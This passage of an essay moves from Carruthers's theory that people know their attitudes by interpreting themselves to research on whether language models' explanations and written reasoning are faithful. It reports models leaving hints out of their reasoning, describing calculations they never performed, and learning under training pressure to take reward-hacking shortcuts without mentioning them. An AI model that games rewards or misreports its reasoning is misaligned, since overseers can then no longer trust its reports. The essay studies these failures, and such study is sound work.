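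In *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, Peters (2014) illustrates a further consequence of the theory with a smoker who says to himself, "I'll stop smoking". Carruthers denies that these words are the smoker's decision, because they will not change what he does unless he also understands them, takes them to apply to himself and has decided to do what they say. On this view, the decision is an unconscious state separate from the words. Carruthers says the same about judgements, and concludes that hardly any attitudes are conscious. This would extend Argument B, since the manager would have to infer her current judgements as well as the beliefs she still holds when asleep.

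That conclusion does not follow from the rest of the theory. Carruthers relies on the popular view that a state is conscious if the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. He argues that if the manager's judgement were available in this way, her mindreading faculty could read it directly. Peters replies in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes* (2014) that the faculty might take in only some of what is available. It evolved to interpret people from the outside, so it may use sights and sounds and ignore judgements. In that case her judgement could be conscious even though she knows of it only by interpretation.

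### The argument from confabulation

Confabulation appears in Argument C only as evidence that self-knowledge can feel direct without being direct. Carruthers argues from it to a stronger conclusion, roughly as follows.

1. People sometimes ascribe attitudes to themselves that they do not have.
2. They cannot tell these false self-ascriptions from true ones.
3. They make such mistakes when the cues they have would also mislead an observer.
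4. This is what we would expect if they were interpreting themselves. Someone who thinks that people only sometimes interpret themselves has to explain when they do so and when they have direct access, and nobody has given an explanation that fits the evidence.
5. A theory with one method of self-knowledge is simpler than a theory with two.
6. So people probably always interpret themselves.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so no single experiment has to be decisive. But the first premise needs cases in which people are wrong about what they currently think. The stocking study doesn't provide such cases, because the shoppers were wrong about why they made their choices. In the choice-blindness surveys, many people may have changed their opinions and then reported them correctly. Carruthers therefore also relies on other evidence.

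Some of the evidence comes from split-brain patients, whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain, usually to treat epilepsy. Peters describes an experiment in which Michael Gazzaniga flashed the instruction "walk!" to the right half of the brain of a patient known as Joe. Joe got up and walked out of the testing van. When someone asked him why, he said at once that he wanted to get a Coke from the house. Speech usually depends on the left half of the brain, which had not received the instruction, so Joe seems to have invented an intention to explain what he was doing, without noticing that he had invented it. Carruthers argues that, for all we can tell by introspection, we may be in the same position.

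Later work has made the division between the two halves look less complete. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two split-brain patients who could detect things anywhere in their visual field, and could often identify and locate them. The patients did about equally well answering in speech or with either hand, although they could not compare things shown on opposite sides. So we can't assume that the half of Joe's brain that spoke had no information about the instruction. But Pinto and colleagues asked their patients what they had seen, not why they had done something, so their results do not show that Joe's explanation was accurate.

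Even on the traditional interpretation, Joe's case is limited evidence. If surgery had cut the speaking half of his brain off from the cause of his action, he would have had to guess why he acted, even if people normally have direct access to their intentions. He may also have formed a real intention to get a Coke once he was on his feet, in which case he was mistaken only about what made him get up.

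Carruthers also cites an experiment in which Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues told people to lift either index finger when they heard a click, the sound of a magnet stimulating their motor cortex. The magnet made them more likely to lift the finger on the side opposite the stimulation. Carruthers writes that the participants claimed to have been aware of deciding to lift that finger. Peters found no such claims in the original paper, which states only that 80% of the participants were unaware that the magnet had affected their responses. These participants were ignorant of a cause of their responses, but the experiment gives us no reason to think that they misreported a decision.

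### Writing against one's own view

Carruthers gives most space to experiments in which students write an essay against their own opinion, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. Researchers tell some students to write the essay. They remind others that they are free to refuse, and may have them sign a statement saying so. According to Carruthers, only the students who felt free to refuse report a more favourable opinion of higher fees afterwards than before.

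In his explanation, a student thinks she has freely done something bad, and feels bad about it. When she reaches the question about fees, she tries out various answers in her head. The answer that she doesn't much mind higher fees makes her essay seem less bad, so it feels right, and she gives it. She then hears what she has said and takes it to be her opinion. On this account she still opposes the increase as much as ever, so she is wrong about what she now believes.

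A simpler explanation, which Dominic Murphy suggested in an online exchange with Carruthers despite being otherwise sympathetic to the theory, is that she has changed her mind. People change their minds for bad reasons, and wanting to feel better could be one of them. Carruthers replies that students will use whatever means of feeling better the researchers offer first. If the first question is about how important tuition fees are, students say that the issue is trivial and then report the same opposition to the increase as before. So their opinion does not seem to change until someone asks for it, and he knows of no plausible way for a question to produce a new belief at that point. He also argues that a student with direct access to her real opinion would know that she was lying, which should make her feel worse.

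The first reply is weaker than it looks. Shah and Velleman distinguish what someone already believes from what she believes as she answers because questions often lead people to make up their minds. A student who has just listed several arguments for higher fees has those arguments in mind when she is asked. Much therefore depends on whether only the students who felt free report a change. If so, Carruthers has a good reason to prefer his own explanation, because the other students have thought of the same arguments.

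### Thirty-nine laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which found a very large effect with only ten people in each condition. Most of the students had to argue for higher tuition fees, but those in Bergen argued for harder exams and those in Tehran for classes at 6 a.m. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, which they thought would go to a university committee.

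The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group had to write against their own view. A second group had the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that it was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and gave them a form to sign. The third group got the same reminder but only had to suggest topics for future committees to consider. Nearly all the laboratories had measured the students' opinions at least a week earlier.

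Students who received the reminder said they had felt freer to refuse. But after they argued against their own view, their opinions did not differ significantly from those of students whom the experimenter had simply told to write. Both groups were less opposed to the proposal than students who had written about something else.

Writing the essay changed students' reports, but the researchers detected no effect of choice. This weakens Carruthers's third premise in particular. An observer who knew that a student had to write an essay would not take it as much evidence of her opinion, just as Bem's observers discounted praise that someone had bought for $20. If students were interpreting themselves in the same way, those with less choice should have changed their reports less. The result fits more easily with the idea that students came to favour higher fees somewhat more by thinking of arguments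 for them. Psychologists in fact borrowed the procedure from research on persuasion. If thinking of arguments did change the students' opinions, they may have reported their new opinions correctly.

Defenders of the older findings object that the students who were simply told to write the essay did not feel forced. On average, they rated their freedom to refuse at about the middle of the scale, so perhaps both groups felt responsible for what they had written. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies found even higher ratings among people who supposedly had little choice, yet still reported support for the theory. Critics who reanalysed the new data also found that, among students who argued against their own view, those who felt freer had changed their opinions more. But this correlation may not mean that feeling free changed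 their opinions, since someone who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade.

A failed replication would be less convincing if many good studies had found the opposite, but Sleegers and colleagues looked for such studies and did not find them. The earlier experiments they collected averaged about 17 people per condition, whereas detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology would take about 86. None was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not publicly committed to a plan of analysis beforehand. Carruthers's claim that students use the first way of feeling better they are offered comes from two papers whose experiments had between 10 and 16 people per condition. The replication did not test that claim, but there is now much less reason to build a theory on it.

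### Sometimes or always

Even if all this evidence were sound, it might show only that people sometimes interpret themselves. Peters (2018), in *Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief*, objects that the evidence suggests at best that people *often* lack direct access to their attitudes. To conclude that they always lack it, Carruthers needs his fourth and fifth premises, about patterns of error and about simplicity.

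Georges Rey challenges the fourth by suggesting that the mind labels the products of its processes, much as a computer marks files with ".doc" or ".jpg". A person could use the labels to tell that she is judging something and not merely wondering about it. She might also overlook them when something else has her attention, just as people can overlook a gorilla in plain view. Her mistakes would then show that she sometimes fails to use the ability, not that she lacks it, just as missing the gorilla doesn't show that people can't see.

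Carruthers compares these labels to fairies at the bottom of the garden, which vanish whenever anyone looks for them. He objects that Rey can explain any mistake afterwards by saying that the person was not paying attention, but cannot predict when mistakes will happen. The objection is fair but limited. Morris's proposed experiments on training people to attend to their own thinking could supply independent evidence about attention, and the replication has made the pattern that Rey was supposed to explain less certain.

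Rey argues against Carruthers using the example of a man lying awake at night. His leg aches, an advertising jingle is going round in his head, and he suddenly pictures an argument with a neighbour. He knows straight away that he resents what she said. But the same picture could go with guilt, shame, or mere irritation at the city for not marking the boundary between their properties. The man has no behaviour to interpret, and knowing what the images are *of* does not reveal his attitude. Carruthers replies that emotions slightly change the face and posture even when someone is lying still, and that the remembered scene may already look wrong or threatening to the man. Carruthers also doubts that people are especially reliable in such cases, since most thoughts of this kind leave no trace to check.

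This reply works better for resentment than for belief. When someone knows that she is judging, and not just supposing, that the shop is closed, there may be no posture or feeling from which she could infer this. When Russell Hurlburt gave people beepers that went off at random and asked what had been in their minds just before, some reported definite thoughts without any words or images. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, defends Carruthers's answer that they probably missed or forgot some fleeting image, perhaps because of the beep itself. He adds that such reports are inconsistent, since some people never make them and others later take them back. That may be right, but if defenders of the theory can set aside every such report, the reports can hardly test it.

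Simplicity is also a weaker argument than it seems, because it counts against a separate monitor or a system of labels but not against Byrne's rule, which requires only ordinary reasoning and the concept of belief. Carruthers has a different objection to that rule. When the manager asks herself whether the candidate would be weak, the answer may come in inner speech, in which case she has expressed her belief but not yet inferred anything about it. If the answer comes as a silent judgement instead, he argues, whatever applies the rule must detect the judgement, which would take an inner sense after all.

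Byrne chooses the silent answer and replies that people can reason from a premise without first detecting that they believe it. This reply seems good. Unless Carruthers can show that this inference differs from others, his theory is no simpler than Byrne's, and he has to show that people in fact learn their beliefs from inner speech.

### Testing for a single faculty

Comparing people's accuracy with observers' is unlikely to settle the matter. Joëlle Proust describes a study in which people memorised pairs of items, spending as long as they liked on each. They correctly judged that they were less likely to remember the pairs that had taken them longer. People who only watched someone else study assumed the reverse. Proust takes this to show that the learners used a different process from the watchers. Carruthers answers that they used the same mindreading faculty, which had learned from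 experiences the watchers did not have. As with the deciders in Morris and colleagues' studies, almost any advantage people have in knowing themselves could come from extra evidence.

A better test is whether people can have one ability without the other. If a monitor detects people's own beliefs, young children might be able to ascribe beliefs to themselves before they can ascribe them to others. Peters cites Henry Wellman and colleagues' review of 178 studies, which found that children come to understand their own false beliefs and other people's at the same age, around four. This is weaker evidence for a single faculty than it looks, because nobody can recognise a *current* belief of her own as false, so the questions about the child's own beliefs must be about what she thought earlier. The studies show that children acquire the idea of a false belief at about four and then apply it to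 everyone. They provide little evidence about how a child knows what she believes now.

Rimkevičius also describes autism research that Carruthers took part in. Among both autistic and non-autistic people, those who were worse at working out what others were thinking tended to be worse at explicitly judging their own performance. When a task only required them to act on their uncertainty without describing it, their results were unrelated to their mindreading ability. A single faculty would explain this, but so would two mechanisms that both depend on a good grasp of concepts such as belief and knowledge.

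### Intentions and the duty to have reasons

Peters thinks that people may be directly aware of at least some intentions. When Itzhak Fried and colleagues electrically stimulated an area of the brain involved in preparing movements, patients reported an urge to move a particular part of the body. Stronger stimulation made the same part move. The urge seems to come from the preparation itself, before there is any movement to interpret. But an urge is not an intention, since someone can have an urge to scratch and intend not to. Carruthers accepts that people know their felt desires without interpretation, so he could accept these reports too.

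Peters's other case is a patient with two rare disorders, one in each hand. The left hand did things that the patient disowned and found distressing. The right hand used whatever objects were nearby, just as inappropriately, but this did not trouble the patient. If one faculty interprets all of a person's behaviour, it is hard to see why it should reject the actions of one hand and accept those of the other. Peters thinks it unlikely that the two hands gave the faculty different information, because the right hand's disorder seems to go with poor mindreading in general. Rimkevičius concedes that the case is difficult, but points out that it is equally difficult for someone who believes in a single introspective mechanism. Neither side can conclude much from one patient.

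Sophie Keeling explains confabulation differently. According to Rimkevičius, she thinks people feel obliged to explain their attitudes, to know the explanation, and to give their reasons and not just causes. When the manager's colleague asks why she thinks the candidate would be weak, "I have no idea" would be embarrassing, so the manager gives a reason about budgets. If Keeling is right, people feel a pressure when asked *why* they believe something that they usually don't feel when asked *what* they believe. The reasons they invent would then be a poor guide to how they know what they believe.

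Rimkevičius replies that Carruthers can accept this desire as one more influence on how people interpret themselves. He adds that it can't explain every case, because people also make mistakes about mere causes, and some deny decisions they made, though they have no obligation to deny them. But Keeling can weaken the argument from confabulation without explaining every case. If the best-known examples come from people's wish to seem reasonable, far fewer examples are left to support the claim that people must interpret themselves to know what they believe.

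### How an interpreter could still know

If Carruthers is right about how people form beliefs about their own attitudes, it may seem doubtful that these beliefs are knowledge. Jordi Fernández argues that the manager could learn what she believes from her inner speech only if she already knew that she usually believes what she says to herself. To have checked that, she would have needed another way to find out what she believes.

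Carruthers answers that we don't require an independent check when we interpret other people. If a friend says that fees are too high and gives no sign of joking or lying, you know what she thinks, even if you have never compared her past statements with a separate record of her beliefs. It is enough that your way of interpreting people is generally reliable, and he thinks the same standard applies to interpreting yourself. BonJour's clairvoyant is a problem for this answer too, but no more than it is for Nichols and Stich's monitor.

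Interpretation also doesn't rule out "privileged" access in Byrne's sense. Carruthers leaves open whether people are more reliable about themselves than about others. He denies only that they have an authority about themselves that nobody else can normally challenge. He thinks being right 80% of the time about oneself and 75% of the time about others would not be enough for such authority.

His theory also gives some idea of when to expect mistakes. Usually the manager's words come from the belief they express, so she will be right if she takes them at face value. It doesn't matter that a resemblance produced the belief, because she is interpreting the belief's effects. She will be wrong when something other than the belief produces the words, such as a wish to feel better about an essay. Interpretation could even succeed where Byrne's rule fails, as in Nick's case, because it can take into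 account feelings such as his dread of spilt salt.

But people will rarely correct themselves in this way if, as Carruthers thinks, they accept the first interpretation of their own words without looking further. The manager's assistant doesn't automatically accept what the manager says about herself, and so may notice sooner that the candidate's name is never on her lists.

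## What language models say about how they reached an answer

Language models also explain their own answers fluently, and researchers can check these explanations more closely than they can check a person's. A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time by calculating what is likely to follow the text so far. Its developers train it on huge amounts of human writing, which sets billions of numbers inside it, and then train it further to give useful answers. They don't write its methods by hand, so they mostly don't know how it reaches a particular answer.

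Many models now write out reasoning before they answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes this "chain of thought" from a free-text explanation of the answer. A model's output depends on what it has already written, so reasoning written before the answer can affect it, while an explanation written afterwards can't. Ericsson and Simon similarly distinguished people who think aloud from people who report later. But reasoning that comes first can still have little effect on the answer. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and the effect on the answers varied a good deal from task to task.

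A report of either kind is faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that written reasoning can be plausible without being faithful. They slanted multiple-choice questions towards particular answers, for instance by starting with solved examples whose correct option was always (A). The models chose those answers more often, but their reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned the slant, much as nobody in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment mentioned the stockings' position.

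### Explaining a sum

Turpin and colleagues inferred what had influenced the models from their answers. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tried to trace the calculation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps:

1. One route through the model estimates roughly how big the total is.
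2. Another route, working in parallel, finds the exact last digit. Since 6 and 9 make 15, this is 5.
3. The model combines the two results. If the total is somewhere in the nineties and ends in 5, it is 95.

Yet when someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school, which includes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. If so, nothing in its training required its explanations to match how it does the sums.

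Other models also add using methods not taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points along a spiral. They propose that the models add by a procedure similar to the movement of a clock's hands.

The tracing captures only a fraction of what Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates, even for a short question, so it can't rule out every other route to the answer. The question put to the model is also ambiguous. "How did you work that out?" could be a request for an account of what happened inside the model or for a method the user can apply. A child doing homework would want the method, and carrying the 1 would be a good answer for her. The model may therefore have been explaining a method rather than trying, and failing, to report its inner process.

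### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most tests of written reasoning use hints. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version:

1. Researchers pick questions that a model answers correctly.
2. They add a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. A second model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

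In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Across six kinds of hint, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young reports that reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not just due to brevity.

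Both of those models are now old. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Their scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its score better than its size did. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. The 12 did not include the strongest closed models of late 2026, and their scores vary too widely to support a confident guess about how those models would do.

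It is also unclear how much of the difference between 25% and 89.9% is due to better models, because the scores depend on how the cases are judged. Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hints came from the user, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that uses only misleading hints may therefore overstate how often a model acknowledges hints in general.

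The scores also depend on where researchers look. Many models keep their reasoning apart from the final answer that the user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* took 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model and searched both texts for words referring to the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives these results:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer leaves it out |
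| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Young suggests from similar figures that models recognise a hint's influence internally and then suppress this in their answers. A keyword search is weak evidence for that, because reasoning such as "the hint says B, but I should check" mentions the hint without acknowledging any influence. A final answer normally just answers the question, so a model can leave out the hint without denying that it mattered. Nobody in these tests asked the models directly whether the hint had changed their answers.

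A model's written reasoning can also describe steps that may never have taken place. When Anthropic asked Claude for the square root of 0.64 and traced its internal computation, it found a step that matched the written reasoning, which was to take the square root of 64. When a problem needed the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but Anthropic found no sign of one. When given a hint about the result, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote down steps that would lead to it. Because the tracing is incomplete, finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

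Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object more generally to tests that alter a question and look for a different answer. Models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and removing a comma can change the answer, so some of the changes that researchers attribute to a hint might have happened anyway. This worry is reasonable for small edits, but less so for a hint that names a particular wrong answer. A model that changed its answer at random would seldom land on that one, especially if the question is open-ended, as in the procedure that *CRoS* describes.

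### Which attribute decided the choice

Models might report ordinary influences better than they report hints added to a prompt. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this with a method much like the one Morris and colleagues used on people choosing homes. They had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all of them. The model picked one and said which single attribute had mattered most.

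For each model and theme, the researchers fitted weights to its choices on 400 problems and used them to predict its choices on 100 new ones. An invented example shows how they inferred the decisive attribute:

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | high | medium | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Safety | low | high | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
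| Durability | high | low | +2 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Adherence | medium | medium | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The contributions add up to +0.4, so the predicted choice is drug A. Efficacy contributes most toward A, so it counts as the decisive attribute. If the model picks A but names durability as decisive, the prediction was correct, but the model's report does not match the inferred attribute.

Across four families of small and mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, the predictions matched 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. This second figure ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning first to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning.

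The inferred attribute is itself an estimate, so we can't conclude that the models were wrong about themselves 39% of the time. Freedman and Toni call it a reconstruction, not the truth about the decision. In the example, efficacy scores 1.2 and durability 1.0, so slightly different weights would reverse the order. Freedman and Toni compared the attribute the model named with the one that best supported the option it actually chose. The two differed in 42% of the closest cases but only 11% of the clearest.

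The 61% figure has a further problem. In about a fifth of cases, the fitted weights predicted the wrong option, so the inferred attribute was the one that best supported the option the model had rejected. A model that sensibly named an attribute favouring its own choice could not have matched it. If models always named such an attribute, the 61% would be equivalent to a match in about 76% of the cases where one was possible.

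Not all the mismatches are errors of estimation, though. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one inferred to best support its choice, the researchers removed one or the other from the problem. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36%. So the inferred attribute was usually the better guide to what mattered, but the named one often made a difference. The models almost never named a plainly irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

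Freedman and Toni also started a fresh session with the same model, showed it the options, and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, but not to choose. The attribute it scored highest matched the inferred one 61.3% of the time. So making the choice seems to have given a model no advantage in identifying what decided it. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, except that the observer here was a copy of the chooser and presumably shared its priorities.

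The researchers use Schwitzgebel's account of belief to conclude that the models have at most a "superficial belief" about what matters in such choices, because the models' explanations only partly reflect the pattern their choices follow.

### Training models to explain themselves

A model that learned to explain its answers from human explanations might explain them more faithfully if it were trained on its own behaviour. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and decides that Jordan did it to be helpful. The researchers then add the word "secretly" before "stayed late". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the model now decides that Jordan wanted to take the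 credit, and leave it out if the decision stays the same.

The second condition improves on the usual hint test, which a model could pass by mentioning every hint. Cheah and colleagues measure the correlation between whether the inserted words changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned them. A model that always or never mentions them scores 0. A model would score 0.66 if it mentioned them in 83 of 100 cases where they had changed its decision and in 17 of 100 where they had not.

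They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when the same models had to explain a decision, they still struggled to mention the words that they could correctly identify as influential when asked directly.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that earn a reward. They rewarded the model whenever its explanation mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had made no difference. The explanation score rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training.

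The improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on random insertions, Llama3.1-8B became slightly better at mentioning phrases that revealed the user's opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. Training on opinions did not help either model with random insertions. The models may have learned which inserted words tend to matter rather than a general habit of reporting whatever influenced them.

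A model's behaviour also changes during training, so explanations that were accurate at the start can go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model can learn to describe its current behaviour even when every training example describes its earlier behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change if, for example, someone removed a hint, and took the correct responses from its behaviour before training. Its behaviour drifted a little during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements about people's stories, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

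This happened only when the training also kept the model's answers close to its original ones. Without that constraint, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues think the examples have to stay roughly true of the model throughout training, though they also found some evidence against this.

They then copied internal activity from one question to another at many points inside the model. Changes that moved its answer also tended to move its explanation in the same direction (r = 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the constraint). This suggests that the explanation draws on some of the same internal states as the answer, which would make it partly grounded, meaning partly produced by what it describes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models are unlikely to introspect, because they generate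 explanations by the same process as answers and have no information about that process. But if explanations and answers draw on the same states, this shared process may be why the explanation changes with the answer.

### Training that makes reports worse

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, whether or not it is an honest report. Models sometimes score well without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage about such shortcuts from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The passage concerns a training run that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning.

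The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who counted only the words would have thought the model was cheating much less.

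Such pressure can have this effect even if the model has no plan to hide anything. A model that loses reward for writing about shortcuts can avoid the loss by no longer taking them or by no longer mentioning them, and unmentioned shortcuts still earn the reward for the task. In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the reward, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning was probably the cause.

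A model's reasoning can become unfaithful even if nobody penalises what it contains. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks that allowed cheating. The paper reports that when they added a common penalty for straying from the original model's outputs, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described really solving the problem. Perhaps the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so innocent-looking reasoning drew a smaller penalty. Guo and colleagues used the same sort of penalty and got more faithful explanations, but they applied it to the model's behaviour while separately training its explanations to be accurate.

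A change in design could also make written reasoning less informative by moving more of the model's computation out of the text. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a news report that OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make a model's reasoning less faithful. According to the report, OpenAI's Astra model has not shown this problem in practice.

### How far this resembles confabulation

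The models' mistakes most resemble human confabulation in the source of their explanations. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves using their culture's theories of why anyone does anything. A language model has learned those theories from text, but they are about people. A woman who says that she carried the 1 is probably right, because someone taught her to add that way. When the model gives the same explanation, it is false, because the model didn't learn that method.

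The comparison is weaker for hints. When the researchers asked the students who liked the lecturer whether this had affected their other ratings, they denied it. In more than half of the cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint and only its final answer left it out. A person who did this would look less like a confabulator than like the people in Grassi and colleagues' experiment who noticed the switched photograph and kept quiet. Even this comparison assumes too much, because confabulating and keeping quiet both depend on what someone believes and intends, and the tests only compare texts.

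Incentives also affect people's explanations. Keeling thinks people invent reasons partly because they feel obliged to have some. A manager who lost her bonus whenever she admitted to a hunch would presumably stop admitting to them, but she could still know that she had them. In Google's run, however, training changed the system that produced both the shortcuts and the reports, so the model may no longer have contained a more accurate account than the one it gave.

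The mistakes are easier to prove in a model than in a person, because researchers can give a model the same question with and without a hint, and it carries nothing over from the first attempt to the second. A student in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study couldn't answer once with "ocean–moon" in her memory and once without it.

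## Tests of whether language models have access to their own states

Researchers can also change a model's internal states and see whether its reports about itself change too. But they disagree about what a model must do to show that it can introspect.

### What would count as introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a fairly lenient standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had written it. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, so they concluded that it was imitating what human writers say. A model also isn't told its "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. But when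 they set Gemini's temperature low, it wrote that its answers had been consistent and not very creative, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting had affected the answers from which Gemini drew its conclusion.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too weak. Suppose a researcher takes a feverish man's temperature while he sleeps and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and the fever caused it, but he has not introspected. Song and colleagues therefore hold that a model introspects only if its way of learning about its states is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four models to write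 a sentence and judge their own sampling temperature. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same text.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, define the relevant outsider as someone who knows only what the model reads and writes. This matters because researchers can look inside a model. If they can read off a state with little computation and more accurately than the model reports it, the model may fail Song and colleagues' test but still pass this one. Passing seems the better verdict to me, because even if a brain scanner could identify the manager's beliefs more reliably than she can, she might still have a special way of knowing them.

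According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues reported a study in 2024 in which they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model on examples of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. But as *Self-Interpretability* points out, it could have done so by simulation. If someone asks what letter its answer would begin with, for example, a model could work out the answer internally and then pick out the first letter. Shah and Velleman suggested something similar for people, who can ask themselves whether p and see what they are inclined to say. A model could learn what it would answer through simulation, but not why it would give that answer.

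Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that an advantage over outsiders is not enough for introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything as a state of the system. To introspect in their sense, a model needs one state that represents another as its own, with content such as "my normal representation was manipulated". They compare this with programming languages in which a program can obtain descriptions of the values it is using.

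This standard applies to claims that models have something like inner sense. Singh and colleagues set aside Carruthers's view that people know their beliefs by interpreting themselves, and Byrne's view that they know them by considering the facts, because a model could meet the conditions of these views more easily. So a model that fails their test might still know its states in one of the ways people may know their beliefs. If Carruthers or Byrne is right, people do not directly inspect their beliefs either.

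### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey requires that a model's state affect its report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. This requirement is meant to rule out models that merely read their own output, as Gemini did with its temperature. Lindsey inserts a concept into the model's "activations", the long lists of numbers that the model's successive layers compute for each piece of text.

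1. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The remainder represented the concept of bread.
2. He told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and that they would do so on some trials.
3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Meanwhile he added the bread pattern to its activations at one layer.
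4. A second model counted the answer as a success only if it made sense, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of what current models can do.

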